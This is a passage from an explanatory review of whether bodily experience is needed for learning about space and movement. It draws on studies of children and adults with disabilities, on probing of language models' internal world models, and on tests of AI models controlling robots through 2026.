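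Many physical disabilities are poor test cases for whether limited movement impairs spatial learning. Cerebral palsy, for example, results from an early brain injury, which can also impair thinking. *Spatial Cognition in Children With Physical Disability* explains that motor and spatial difficulties tend to occur together in children with cerebral palsy, but that the injury could have caused both.

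Spinal muscular atrophy offers a clearer test. In this inherited disease, nerve cells in the spinal cord degenerate and the muscles become very weak. Children with the intermediate form can sit but can't crawl or walk. Rivière's laboratory tested toddlers with this form who had never crawled, walked or driven a motorised wheelchair, and compared them with healthy children of the same age.

- In the first experiment, 12 children saw an object under one of several cups on a tray. The experimenter turned the tray halfway round before they could search. The two groups did equally well.
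- In the second, 14 children had to work out which of three places held an object that had moved while hidden from view. The children with the disease did better than the healthy ones.
- The third tested 12 French-speaking children on words for spatial relations. Both groups understood the words equally well, but the children with the disease were better at producing them. Their lead was especially clear for "in front of" and "behind", which children usually find difficult.

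A study of a dozen children could easily miss a small deficit. But in two of the three experiments, the children who had never moved around by themselves did better than those who had, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that these skills require crawling. Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière conclude that moving around by oneself is neither necessary nor sufficient for developing them.

They suggest that the children might make up for the missing experience in two ways, through attention and through language. In the second experiment the children were slower than the others to start reaching on the first trial, but not on the next, so weak muscles alone can't explain the delay. The children may have been studying the scene more carefully. Language may help because a child who can't fetch a toy has to persuade an adult to fetch it, and so has a strong reason to learn words for places. The child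 may then learn from the adult's movements what other children learn from their own.

Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière warn that the brains of these children may develop differently, so the results are weak evidence of how healthy children learn. This matters less for the learning claim than for child psychology, because one unusual way of gaining the same knowledge is enough to show that the usual way isn't the only one. But the children could see and reach for things, so they had not learned about space without moving at all.

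### Recognising movements one has never made

When we watch someone play the guitar, our brain prepares some of the same movements. One theory holds that we need this imitation, called motor simulation, to understand quickly what the other person is doing. If so, people born without arms should find it harder to recognise a guitarist's arm movements, because they can't simulate them.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016), in *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation*, tested how well five people born without upper limbs could recognize and interpret other people's actions. An actress mimed familiar actions, and the researchers showed longer and longer clips until the viewer named the action. The five needed no more of the clip than other people did. They were also generally good at judging an actor's state of mind or the likely outcome of an action from the movements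 alone.

The same study included a harder test, in which viewers saw only a few moving dots at the actor's joints. Three of the five did worse with arm actions, but two didn't, and the researchers concluded that vision could be enough even with so little information. They revised this conclusion in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023), which added three more people and analysed all eight. The group still recognised mimed actions normally. In the dot test, though, the seven who had legs typically recognised 10 of 20 arm actions and 18 of 20 leg actions, compared with 14 and 17 for people with typical limbs. The eighth, who had neither full arms nor legs, did worse than the comparison group on both kinds.

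When the researchers showed the same 20 arm actions as ordinary mimes, the group recognised almost all of them. So the participants knew the actions but had trouble recognising them from so little information. Vannuscorps and Caramazza now think that people can recognise ordinary actions by sight alone and use motor simulation when the picture is poor. The sample was only eight people, and some had a partial arm or a few fingers. One had fully working hands just below the shoulders, so "born without upper limbs" didn't always mean having no experience of using a hand.

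Other studies support the same conclusion under ordinary conditions. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that some people with faces paralysed from birth recognise expressions as well as other people do. *Effect of biomechanical constraints in the hand laterality judgment task* describes a man born without arms who could tell whether drawings showed left or right hands as quickly and accurately as other people. Like them, he took longer over hand positions that are awkward to adopt, although he had never adopted any of them. Psychologists had commonly explained this delay by assuming that people imagine turning their own hand to match the drawing.

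### Seeing for the first time

In 1688, William Molyneux asked about a person born blind who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch. If that person were suddenly cured, would they recognise the shapes by sight alone? A yes would suggest that sight and touch represent shape in a common way from the start. Molyneux thought the answer was no, and *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* notes that the philosophers Locke and Berkeley agreed.

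In 2011, Held and colleagues tested five patients aged between 8 and 17 who had gained useful sight after treatment. According to *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration*, the patients could tell objects apart by sight, but at first they couldn't match what they saw with what they had felt.

Their failure supports the view that people have to learn how seen shapes correspond to felt ones. However, the philosopher John Schwenkler objected that the patients may not yet have been able to see the shapes properly. Matching one picture to another may only require comparing simple features, such as the number of lines, rather than seeing a cube as a solid object. *Obstacles to Testing Molyneux's Question Empirically* discusses this objection and the difficulty of designing a test that avoids it. If Schwenkler is right, the experiment doesn't settle whether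 somebody who saw a cube clearly would recognise it at once.

*Restoring Vision through "Project Prakash"* reports on a project that treats blind children and studies how they learn to see. Many of the children acquire impressive visual skills even after several years of blindness, though some aspects of their vision stay poor. Moving images help them separate objects from the background, and they can later apply what they learned to still pictures.

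### What blind people know about appearances

A person blind from birth can explore the shape of a cup by touch, but has no direct way to find out the colour of a banana. They have to learn about colour from other people or by reasoning, so their knowledge of colour is the closest human case to learning from text.

Blind people learn a surprising amount this way. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants named the colours of fruits and vegetables very accurately, although a few did not. But when the researchers asked them to sort fruits and vegetables into groups, the blind participants didn't group them by colour.

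Blind people's knowledge of animals has a different kind of gap. Kim and colleagues asked blind and sighted people to compare animals by features such as colour, size and shape. Both groups ranked elephants and rhinos as larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group ranked bears as larger than cows. People often mention that elephants are huge but have much less reason to mention how a bear compares with a cow, so a blind person may never find out.

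Later studies found the same mixture of similarities and differences. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted people shared much of their knowledge but differed in fine detail, most of all about animals. Blind participants gestured less often than sighted ones for animals and for things people don't handle, but just as often for things people do handle. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind and sighted people differed most in judging how similar two birds are, but that blind participants' brains had still developed areas specialised for living things.

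### What would carry over to a machine

The people and animals in these studies inherited their brains from ancestors who moved and saw. A toddler who has never crawled may learn about space easily because evolution has already prepared the brain for it. An artificial neural network has no such ancestors, so it would have to get the same preparation from its design or training data, and studies of children can't show whether that is possible. The brain can also reorganise itself when a sense is missing. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* notes that in people born blind, an area that normally handles vision also responds to language, which may help them understand difficult sentences.

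None of these people lacked sight, movement and touch all at once. The toddlers with weak muscles could see and reach, the adults without arms could see and mostly walk, and the blind adults could walk and touch. One ability may make up for the loss of another, so evidence that people can manage without walking or without sight doesn't show that a system could manage without both, as a model trained only on text must. All of these people also grew up among others who talked to them and fetched things for them.

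If a toddler who can't crawl learns what "behind" means by watching and listening, then what the toddler saw and heard contained enough information for a suitable learner. A recording of the same scenes might contain enough too, although the toddler could also choose where to look and ask for things. The results for blind adults give a similar reason to expect that text contains many facts about how things look, but is missing some that people rarely write down.

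The carousel experiment is evidence that movement matters, but the kittens had only about 168 hours of light in which to learn, and the riders may not have been paying attention. A developer can train a program on far more video than that and make it process every frame, so slow learning is less of an obstacle for a program than for a kitten. The riders may also have done badly because they had never linked what they saw to their own movements. Any AI that learned from recordings and then had to control a robot would have the same problem.

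People born without arms recognised ordinary actions but had trouble when the actions were shown as only a few dots. An AI supervising a hired worker through a poor camera might have similar trouble if it had no other way to fill in the missing detail. These studies tested whether people could find, name, compare and recognise things. Someone can recognise violin playing without being able to play, and none of the studies tested whether people could carry out a skilled movement they had never practised.

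## What models trained without bodies know about space and physical objects

Language models are a cleaner test than toddlers of what can be learned from recorded data alone, because they have no inherited brain. Researchers can also read every number inside a model and change some of them to see what happens, which they can't do with a toddler's brain.

A model can do well on one kind of knowledge about space and objects and badly on another, so the results depend on which kind researchers test. Some of this knowledge consists of facts that are easy to state, such as that Lisbon lies west of Madrid. Some requires reasoning about a scene, such as working out where a mug's handle will point after half a turn. Some is part of the feel of movement, such as knowing how hard to grip a wet glass, and people find it difficult to describe.

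### How researchers look for a world model

A language model turns each token of a text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in a series of steps called layers. Researchers look for a world model in the activations and in the model's answers.

- *Probing.* They train a simple program, the probe, to read a fact about the world from the activations, such as the location of a city. If it succeeds on cities left out of its training, the activations contain information about location.
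- *Intervention.* They change the activations and check whether the model's output changes to match. If it does, the model uses the information.
- *Behavioural tests.* They ignore the activations and check whether the model's answers fit together, especially in situations unlike those in its training data.

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Using probes, they could still read the positions of the pieces from the model's activations. When they edited this internal board, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) called such game models the clearest evidence that a system can learn a world model just by predicting the next token.

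### Reading a map from a language model

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for a map of the world in Llama-2, a family of ordinary language models from Meta. They collected the names of 39,585 places, including cities, lakes and buildings, and built a probe.

1. Feed each name, such as "Caspian Sea", to the model and save the activations at the name's last token. In the largest version, that is a list of 8,192 numbers.
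2. Put the lists in a table *A*, with one row per place, and the true latitudes and longitudes in a table *Y*.
3. Find the weights *W* that make ‖*Y* − *AW*‖<sup>2</sup> + *λ*‖*W*‖<sup>2</sup> as small as possible.
4. Apply these weights to places left out of step 3, and compare the predicted coordinates with the true ones.

The product *AW* is the probe's prediction, in which each coordinate is a weighted sum of activations. For example, if there were only two activations, with values of 4 and 2, weights of 10 and 5 would give a latitude of 50 degrees. The first part of the formula in step 3 adds up the squared errors. The second part penalizes large weights, so that the probe is less likely to fit accidental patterns, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. This method is called ridge regression, and the best weights are *W* = (*A*<sup>T</sup>*A* + *λI*)<sup>−1</sup>*A*<sup>T</sup>*Y*,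 where *I* is the identity matrix.

Gurnee and Tegmark scored the predictions with *R*<sup>2</sup>, which compares a probe's squared errors with those from always guessing the average location. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. Probes of the largest Llama-2 model scored 0.911 for the world and 0.864 for the United States, but only 0.359 for New York City. Many of the New York places were obscure, such as schools and housing blocks. A more flexible probe did little better, which suggests that the model holds the information in a simple form.

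A probe could score well even if the model registered only which country each place was in, because the probe could learn the countries' locations from its training data. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore left one country at a time out of that data. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself. The share rose from 7.1% to 16.4% when the probe had not been trained on the place's country, compared with 50% for random guessing. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not the right spot, and they considered this only weak evidence that the model has a map of its own.

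Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the same kind of probe on static word vectors instead of a language model. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers that summarises which other words tend to occur near a word. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each place name. He also tried vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which differ between places that share a name.

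| What the probe read | *R*<sup>2</sup> (latitude / longitude) | Typical (median) error |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Vectors for Wikipedia articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Llama-2-7B, the smallest Llama-2 model | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km |

Word vectors contain geographic information because people in different regions write about different things and in different ways. For instance, the vectors for eastern place names are closer to those for British spellings such as "organising", while the vectors for western place names are closer to those for American universities.

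The language model is clearly more precise, but most of its advantage comes from putting places in the right country. Always guessing the average location of a place's country would score at least 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2-7B's predictions and the true locations was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, where 1 would be perfect. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, every method did worse than guessing the average location. He concludes that successful probing can't by itself distinguish a map from word associations, but he doesn't claim that language models have no map.

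Experiments that change a model's internal activations provide better evidence. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single unit in Llama-2 whose activity tracked when songs, films and books came out, and they could change the decade the model gave by fixing that unit's value. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes a similar experiment with places. Researchers shifted a model's activations for a city away from the values that matched its true coordinates, and the model got worse at naming the city's country. Williams points out that being sure the model was using a map would require comparing this effect with the effects of rival explanations, including patterns of words that occur together.

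The outcome of this argument matters little for the learning claim. If simple word associations can place a city roughly on the globe, then ordinary text must contain a good deal of geography, whether or not a model arranges it as a map. The arrangement matters more when a task requires something people haven't written down, such as a way around a closed road.

### Lost in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and the streets between them, and wrote out millions of taxi rides as a start, a destination and a list of turns. They trained models to predict the next turn, one on shortest routes and another on routes made of random turns.

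Both models seemed to have learned the city's layout. Nearly all their predicted turns were legal, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route model were as short as possible. The team then added detours by replacing some of that model's turns with the legal turn it had ranked lowest. When each turn had a 10% chance of being replaced, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 6%. A person who has memorised one route to the office can be just as lost when a street along it is closed.

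Another of their tests compared pairs of routes that ended at the same corner and had the same destination. Any continuation possible after one route is also possible after the other, so a model with an accurate map should accept the same continuations after both. The shortest-route model scored 0.10 out of 1, and the wandering model scored 0.50. When the researchers drew a map from the wandering model's routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

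GPT-4 showed the same weakness. It solved every seating puzzle whose clues determined where everyone sat, but scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the wandering model's activations and found a much better map than its behaviour suggested. A probe could identify the taxi's current position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. The researchers then edited the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection, one move from its destination. The model chose the correct turn for the new intersection in 93% of 200 trials, compared with 8% when the edit was for a random intersection and 0% without an edit.

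According to Beckmann and colleagues, the model makes mistakes because it loses track of where it is. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activations, so a weak signal for the right intersection can get lost among signals for the wrong ones. This happens most when the taxi has made 60 or more turns and is at least 20 turns from its destination, which was rare in training. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the true position, the share of test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with frequent detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

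This answers the earlier criticism only for the wandering model. In the shortest-route model, the probe could identify just 12.7% of intersections that reliably, and the model failed every ride in the detour test that Beckmann and colleagues ran. It could find the shortest way across Manhattan without having a proper map of it.

The two models differed in both size and training data, but the results from a third model suggest that the data explains the gap. This model was as large as the one trained on wandering routes but learned from slightly varied shortest routes, and it did almost as badly as the first model. Vafa and colleagues saw a similar contrast in Othello. A model trained on championship games failed immediately when they forced it to make unusual moves, while one trained on randomly generated games continued almost perfectly.

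A body helps a learner partly by letting it wander, as when a child crawls under a table and finds out what is there. The taxi experiments suggest that recordings of someone else's wandering can serve the same purpose, at least in a world as simple as a street grid. But people mostly write about routes that worked and moves that made sense, so internet text is probably more like the championship games than the random ones.

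### Predicting planets without finding gravity

A physical law is harder to learn than a street map because it can't be observed directly. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Newton later explained why with gravity, the same force that makes apples fall. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would also get from predicting orbits to learning the force behind them. They trained it on the positions of simulated planets until it could predict orbits accurately, even in solar systems that weren't in its training data.

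The researchers then gave the model a few examples of the gravitational force at points along an orbit and had it predict the rest. A physicist who knows Newton's law needs very few examples to do this. The model's predicted forces fitted no sensible law, and when the researchers repeated the test on different groups of solar systems, the forces fitted a different law each time. They concluded that the model had learned separate rules of thumb that worked for particular tasks.

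Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the model received its data. The earlier team had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token. At the start of training, the model had no indication that interval 3,500 was next to interval 3,501. Liu and colleagues used the actual numbers instead, and added small random errors during training so that the model would learn to recover from its own mistakes.

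Predictions improved, but the model still fitted an ellipse to the planet's past positions, as Kepler did, instead of calculating the force on it, as Newton did. When the model could use the last 100 positions, a probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an *R*<sup>2</sup> of about 0.998, but the force only at about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues restricted the model to the last two positions, the probe read the force at about 0.999 and the ellipse at about 0.9. Two positions show where the planet is and roughly how fast it is moving, which is enough for Newton's method but not for fitting an ellipse.

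Neither version had a body, so the difference came entirely from how much of the past the model could use. This is evidence against the idea that only a moving creature can learn a physical law. But Liu and colleagues chose their settings knowing which law they were looking for, so finding an unknown law this way would be harder. The version that found the force also predicted the distant future less accurately than the one that fitted ellipses, so training a model to predict well doesn't necessarily lead it to the underlying law.

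The taxi model learned only from turns, and the planet model only from coordinates. A language model has an easier task because its training text includes street guides and physics textbooks that state Newton's law. But it may lack the ability to apply this information to a particular scene.

### Questions about rough skins and rotated sevens

For *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025), Yang, Wang and colleagues wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining something. Some are about touch, hearing, taste or smell, such as which of four fruits has the roughest skin, or whether frying fish is louder than steaming it. Others are about colours, shapes, symbols and the body, such as which way the opening of the number 7 faces after a 45-degree turn, or whether your elbows are higher than your hips when you stand with your hands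 behind your back.

| | All questions | Visual questions | Touch, hearing, taste and smell |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86.00% | 85.20% | 88.00% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (best overall) | 69.04% | 60.00% | 91.63% |
| Qwen2-72B, trained on text | 62.32% | 52.75% | 86.25% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, the same model with added training on images | 63.89% | 54.45% | 87.50% |

The text-only model did almost as well as people on questions about touch, hearing, taste and smell, although it had none of these senses. Like every other model, it did far worse on visual questions. The models did fairly well on colours and worst on symbols, followed by body positions and then geometry, where the answer depends on mentally turning, folding or moving something.

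The models may have failed on questions about a changed shape because people almost never write down the answers. People often write that pineapples are rough, so a model can recall that fact, but it has to work out which way a tilted 7 faces. Yang and colleagues also suspect that questions about a changed shape take more steps of reasoning. The models' lack of senses seems a less likely explanation, because their scores for touch and smell were not also poor.

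Training on images helped very little. Across four pairs of models, in which one model was the other after further training that included images, the average gain was 2.32 percentage points. This supports the doubt that pictures alone can supply what a body does. But these models learned mostly from still pictures with captions, such as a mug seen from one side and labeled "mug". A model that watched someone turn the mug, or could turn it in a simulation, might learn more.

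Training on the questions made a much larger difference. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, improved from 58.21% to 79.29% on the rest of the set after training on part of it. On the three hardest kinds of visual question, it averaged 67.26%, while people averaged 90.67%. Part of the original gap between the model and people therefore came from lack of practice rather than lack of a body. But the same training didn't noticeably improve the Qwen2 models.

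The human scores come from only seven graduate students. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so their scores don't show how well current models reason about space.

The same team also tested whether models represent a word such as "small" as closer to "little" than to "big". The best result, 72.21%, came from BERT, an old text-only model. Opposites are hard to distinguish by context because people use "small" and "big" in much the same sentences. A child can also learn the difference from physical experience, such as trying to lift a big box.

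### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game

All the tests so far have used models that learned from a fixed set of data. But Held's experiment with kittens suggested that control, the chance to act and see what changes, may be what matters. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, measures how well an AI agent uses that chance. It puts the agent in small game-like environments without instructions, so the agent has to experiment to learn what its actions do and what counts as winning.

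People can solve all the environments. When the foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. These three scores come from the foundation's own reports and can be compared with each other. GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with different software, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context during a long game. The gap between the two September scores suggests that some of the remaining difficulty was in keeping track of earlier events rather than in understanding the games.

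The agent interacts with its environment without a body. It receives a description of the screen, chooses an action and receives the new screen, which depends on that action. This fits what Ma and Narayanan call a digital agent, one whose outputs influence its later inputs. Nothing in the environment has weight, and the agent can't hurt itself. Calling a game piece that the agent steers around the screen a simulated body would mean that the cursor in a word processor is one too.

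The rise from March's 0.50% over the next six months greatly weakened the argument that a system without a body can't learn how a new environment works. It fits the prediction that models get better at reasoning when they can act and receive reliable feedback, whether or not they have a body. It doesn't prove that feedback caused the improvement, because developers change many things between models and may have trained them on similar games. The environments are also far simpler than a kitchen. They respond the same way every time, and the agent has unlimited time to think before each move.

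### The feel of movement

In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared language models' ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings people had given. The ratings covered abstract qualities, such as how pleasant a word is, and how strongly the word involves each of the senses. They also covered movement, such as how much one uses a hand or foot with the thing the word names. The models agreed with people most on the abstract qualities, less on the senses and least on movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people on ratings related to vision.

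This result is compatible with the high scores for touch and taste in the study by Yang and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. People write comparisons of fruit skins often enough for a model to learn which is roughest, but they rarely write down how much of their experience of a doorknob comes through the hand. Blind adults' knowledge of animals had the same kind of gap.

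Word ratings are also an indirect way to study movement. Someone who can't ride a bicycle could still correctly say that riding one mostly involves the legs. Conversely, a model with poor ratings might control a machine well if it had learned from recordings of the machine's movements, as models that control robots do. None of the studies in this section required a model to grip, push or balance anything.

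For a network-only AI that directs hired people, difficulty understanding how a scene is laid out could be a greater handicap than having no feel for movement. A plumber, for example, already knows how hard to turn a wrench but needs the AI to say which valve to close. An instruction to close the left-hand valve is dangerous if the AI has pictured the pipes from the wrong side.

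## Whether movement skills can be learned from video and simulation

A model can know which valve to close without being able to turn it. Controlling a robot tests the physical skill, because the model has to produce movements and not just describe them. If handling objects can be learned only by doing it, a model trained on recordings should fail as soon as an engineer connects it to a robot arm.

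### Where robots get their training data

Developers teach robots to move with four main kinds of data.

- *Human video.* The internet holds an enormous amount of video of people using their hands. It shows how the hands move but not how hard they press, and a robot's body differs from a human one.
- *Remote control.* A person steers the robot, often by moving a matching copy of it, while a computer records the camera images and the commands together. Operators typically repeat a task of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times.
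- *Simulation.* A virtual robot practises in a program that calculates how objects move and collide. Developers can run thousands of copies at once, and nothing breaks.
- *The robot's own trials.* A physical robot tries a task repeatedly, and reinforcement learning makes the movements that worked more likely. This is slow, and mistakes can damage the machine.

Only remote control and the robot's own trials record what happens when a real machine carries out a command. Both are expensive, so some companies increasingly rely on video. Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* describes how Tesla has workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they do chores such as folding T-shirts.

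### From camera image to motor command

A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, usually works in a loop.

1. The model converts the camera images, an instruction such as "put the plate on the stove" and the current positions of the robot's joints into lists of numbers.
2. It processes these lists in a network that usually began as an ordinary vision-language model, so it already connects the word "plate" with pictures of plates.
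3. It puts out a short series of movements. Each one may consist of seven numbers for an arm, with three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it opens.
4. Conventional software works out the joint angles that would put the gripper there, and the motors turn the joints.
5. The cameras take new pictures, and the loop starts again.

In the simplest form of training, the model, which roboticists call a policy, learns to copy a human operator. Developers look for the weights *θ* that minimize ∑<sub>*t*</sub> ‖*π*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*o*<sub>*t*</sub>, *ℓ*) − *a*<sub>*t*</sub>‖<sup>2</sup>, where *o*<sub>*t*</sub> is what the robot's sensors recorded at moment *t*, *ℓ* is the instruction, *a*<sub>*t*</sub> is the movement the operator chose, and *π*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*o*<sub>*t*</sub>, *ℓ*) is the movement the model outputs.

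Small errors tend to build up when a robot copies demonstrations. If the gripper ends up a centimetre too far left, the next picture looks slightly different from anything in the demonstrations, so the next movement is likely to be worse. Developers can counter this by adding demonstrations in which the operator recovers from mistakes, or by letting the robot practise by itself, which is much cheaper in simulation.

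### The sim-to-real gap

*The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) lists sagging arms and drifting camera calibration among the causes of the sim-to-real gap. Simulators also have trouble with friction and soft materials.

Developers narrow the gap between simulation and reality with domain randomisation, which means training a policy in many simulated worlds that differ in friction, mass, lighting and motor delays. They look for the policy parameters *θ* that maximise the average score across *N* worlds, (1/*N*) ∑<sub>*i*</sub> *J*(*θ*, *ξ*<sub>*i*</sub>), where *ξ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the settings for world *i* and *J* is the policy's score there. If the worlds vary widely enough, the real one may fall within their range. In 2019, OpenAI used this method to train a robot hand that could turn the faces of a real Rubik's cube, although it had been trained only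 in simulation.

The method can teach a robot to use more force than it needs. To hold a mug between two fingers, each finger has to press with a force of at least *mg*/(2*μ*), where *mg* is the mug's weight and *μ* is the coefficient of friction. For a 300-gram mug, that is about 2.9 newtons if *μ* is 0.5, but 4.9 newtons if the mug is wet and *μ* is 0.3. A policy that has to succeed in every simulated world learns to press hard enough for the wet mug, which could crush a paper cup. A robot that could feel the mug begin to slip could start gently and press harder only when necessary.

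Learning in simulation works better when the AI will also act in a simulated world. In 2025, Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented Dreamer 4, which learned a world model of Minecraft from recordings of people playing. The agent then practised inside this model, without playing the game itself. In the real game, it found diamonds in fewer than one game in a hundred, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. SIMA 2, the successor to the game-playing agent SIMA, kept improving in unfamiliar games by attempting tasks that another AI model set and scored.

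These results are good evidence that an agent can learn long sequences of actions from recordings and imagined practice. They are much weaker evidence that it can learn to handle objects, because a game character picks up a stone at the press of a key, and the agent never has to adjust its grip for a wet one.

### A million hours of video and 62 hours of robots

*V-JEPA 2* (2025), from researchers at Meta, provides a better test of how far video can replace practice on a real machine. They trained a model to predict missing parts of a scene, using more than 1 million hours of internet video. The video included no motor commands, so at that point the model could predict what would happen next but not what a particular movement of a robot arm would cause.

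The researchers then trained it further on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. To set a task, they gave the model a picture of the desired result. The model predicted the outcomes of possible movements and chose those whose predicted results were closest to the picture. Using this method, robot arms in two laboratories picked up objects and put them down elsewhere, though neither laboratory had supplied any training data.

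The model was trained on about 16,000 hours of video for every hour of robot recordings. Like Held's riding kittens, it at first saw movement that it did not control. It still needed a small amount of data from a robot to learn to connect what it saw with controlling movement, and the task was one of the easiest in robotics.

### Chatbots in charge of robots

Researchers have also put general-purpose models in charge of robots. In August 2025, eight Anthropic employees who weren't robotics experts tried to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. According to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), the team with access to the company's model Claude took about half as long as the team without it. At the time, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the work alone because it got stuck trying to connect to the robot.

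Less than a year later, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated the exercise with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human team. A researcher only plugged in a laptop, entered the first prompt and approved commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, Opus 4.7 took an average of under 10 minutes in total, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 for the team without it. Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball, because it steered the dog into position but then pushed the ball with too little control. Since the dog's built-in software did the walking, the experiment mainly tested how fast an AI could write programs for an unfamiliar machine.

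*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether models could run errands with a small wheeled robot in an office. The tasks included finding a delivery, working out which bag held the butter and taking it to someone. The model only had to give commands such as "drive forward" or "go to this point on the map". The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks, while people controlling the same robot completed 95%. Gemini ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind had trained to reason about robots, completed 27%. It may have been built on a smaller model, so the comparison doesn't prove that the robot training was useless.

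Many of the failures had little to do with movement. When the person they were looking for had left their usual place, no model noticed and asked where the person had gone. Some models picked points on the far side of a wall and tried to go straight there. One robot drove off the edge of a staircase while the model was trying to photograph the stairs.

Spinelli and Martins (2026), in *Embodied GPT-5.1*, had an OpenAI model steer another small wheeled robot towards a toy penguin. The model received one still picture at a time and chose how far to drive or turn. The robot touched the penguin in four of five trials. In the fifth, it got stuck on a table leg, which it had no sensor to detect. When asked to knock the penguin over, the model succeeded in two of five trials. In one run, the penguin disappeared from view as the robot drove past, and the model correctly inferred that it was to the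 left. Spinelli and Martins see this as a challenge to the view that a mind needs a body to develop a world model. It is at most a small challenge, because there were only ten trials, the commands were very simple, and the model soon mistook another toy in the background for its target.

Direct control of an arm proved much harder. In *Claude plays robotics* (July 2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues had models move a simulated arm in a kitchen by choosing each movement of the gripper. Each model completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks. Much of the difficulty was in seeing rather than moving. When the researchers gave the best model, Claude Mythos Preview, a pointer it could place on an image to find out what was there and how far away, its success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. This fits the earlier finding that models have particular trouble understanding how a scene is laid out.

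### The jump in autumn 2026

Two months later, GPT-6 Astra did far better than earlier models. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Astra completed 22.48% of the trials, slightly more than the best of 40 publicly listed robot policies, which completed 19.34%. π<sub>0.5</sub>, a policy from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, completed 6.91%. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5, given the same controls as Astra, completed 0.88%.

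Astra's advantage over robot policies was clearest on tasks that depended on understanding or remembering something, and it did worst on tasks that required precision. It completed 60% of attempts at arranging digits to make the largest number, a task on which no robot policy reached 5%. But it never inserted tubes into a rack, which the best policy did 59% of the time, and it built a tower in only 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best policy at that task. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports a separate memory test in which Astra succeeded in 92.1% of simulated trials, compared with 60.8% for the best listed policy.

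Zhang and colleagues didn't train Astra on robot data for their test, but OpenAI may have done so earlier, so we can't tell from Astra's results how much a model can learn without bodily data. Ilie and colleagues at Anthropic say that their models' progress didn't come from a concerted effort to improve robotics, which is better evidence that general training carries over to robots.

On physical machines, results depend heavily on how much time the model gets. In *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (Jia, Lin and colleagues, 2026), Astra wrote and revised its own programs while controlling real robot arms. It succeeded in at least 80% of trials in seven of eight task setups, including assembling parts, throwing an object at a target and folding a towel. Successful attempts took 11 to 51 minutes on average, depending on the task. A faster version of the system cut those times by more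 than half on the five setups where the researchers tried it.

Leet and colleagues tested nine models on six tasks with a real two-armed robot, allowing only 40 actions per attempt and giving partial credit for unfinished work. The best models averaged 45 to 48% and seldom finished a task. Between July and October 2026, the record score doubled every 53.9 days. That trend can't last much longer, since one more doubling would almost reach the maximum, but it suggests that tests from early 2026 are already a poor guide to what models can do. Physical trials are also risky. Zhang and colleagues stopped theirs after 33 attempts because Astra's movements had damaged the equipment.

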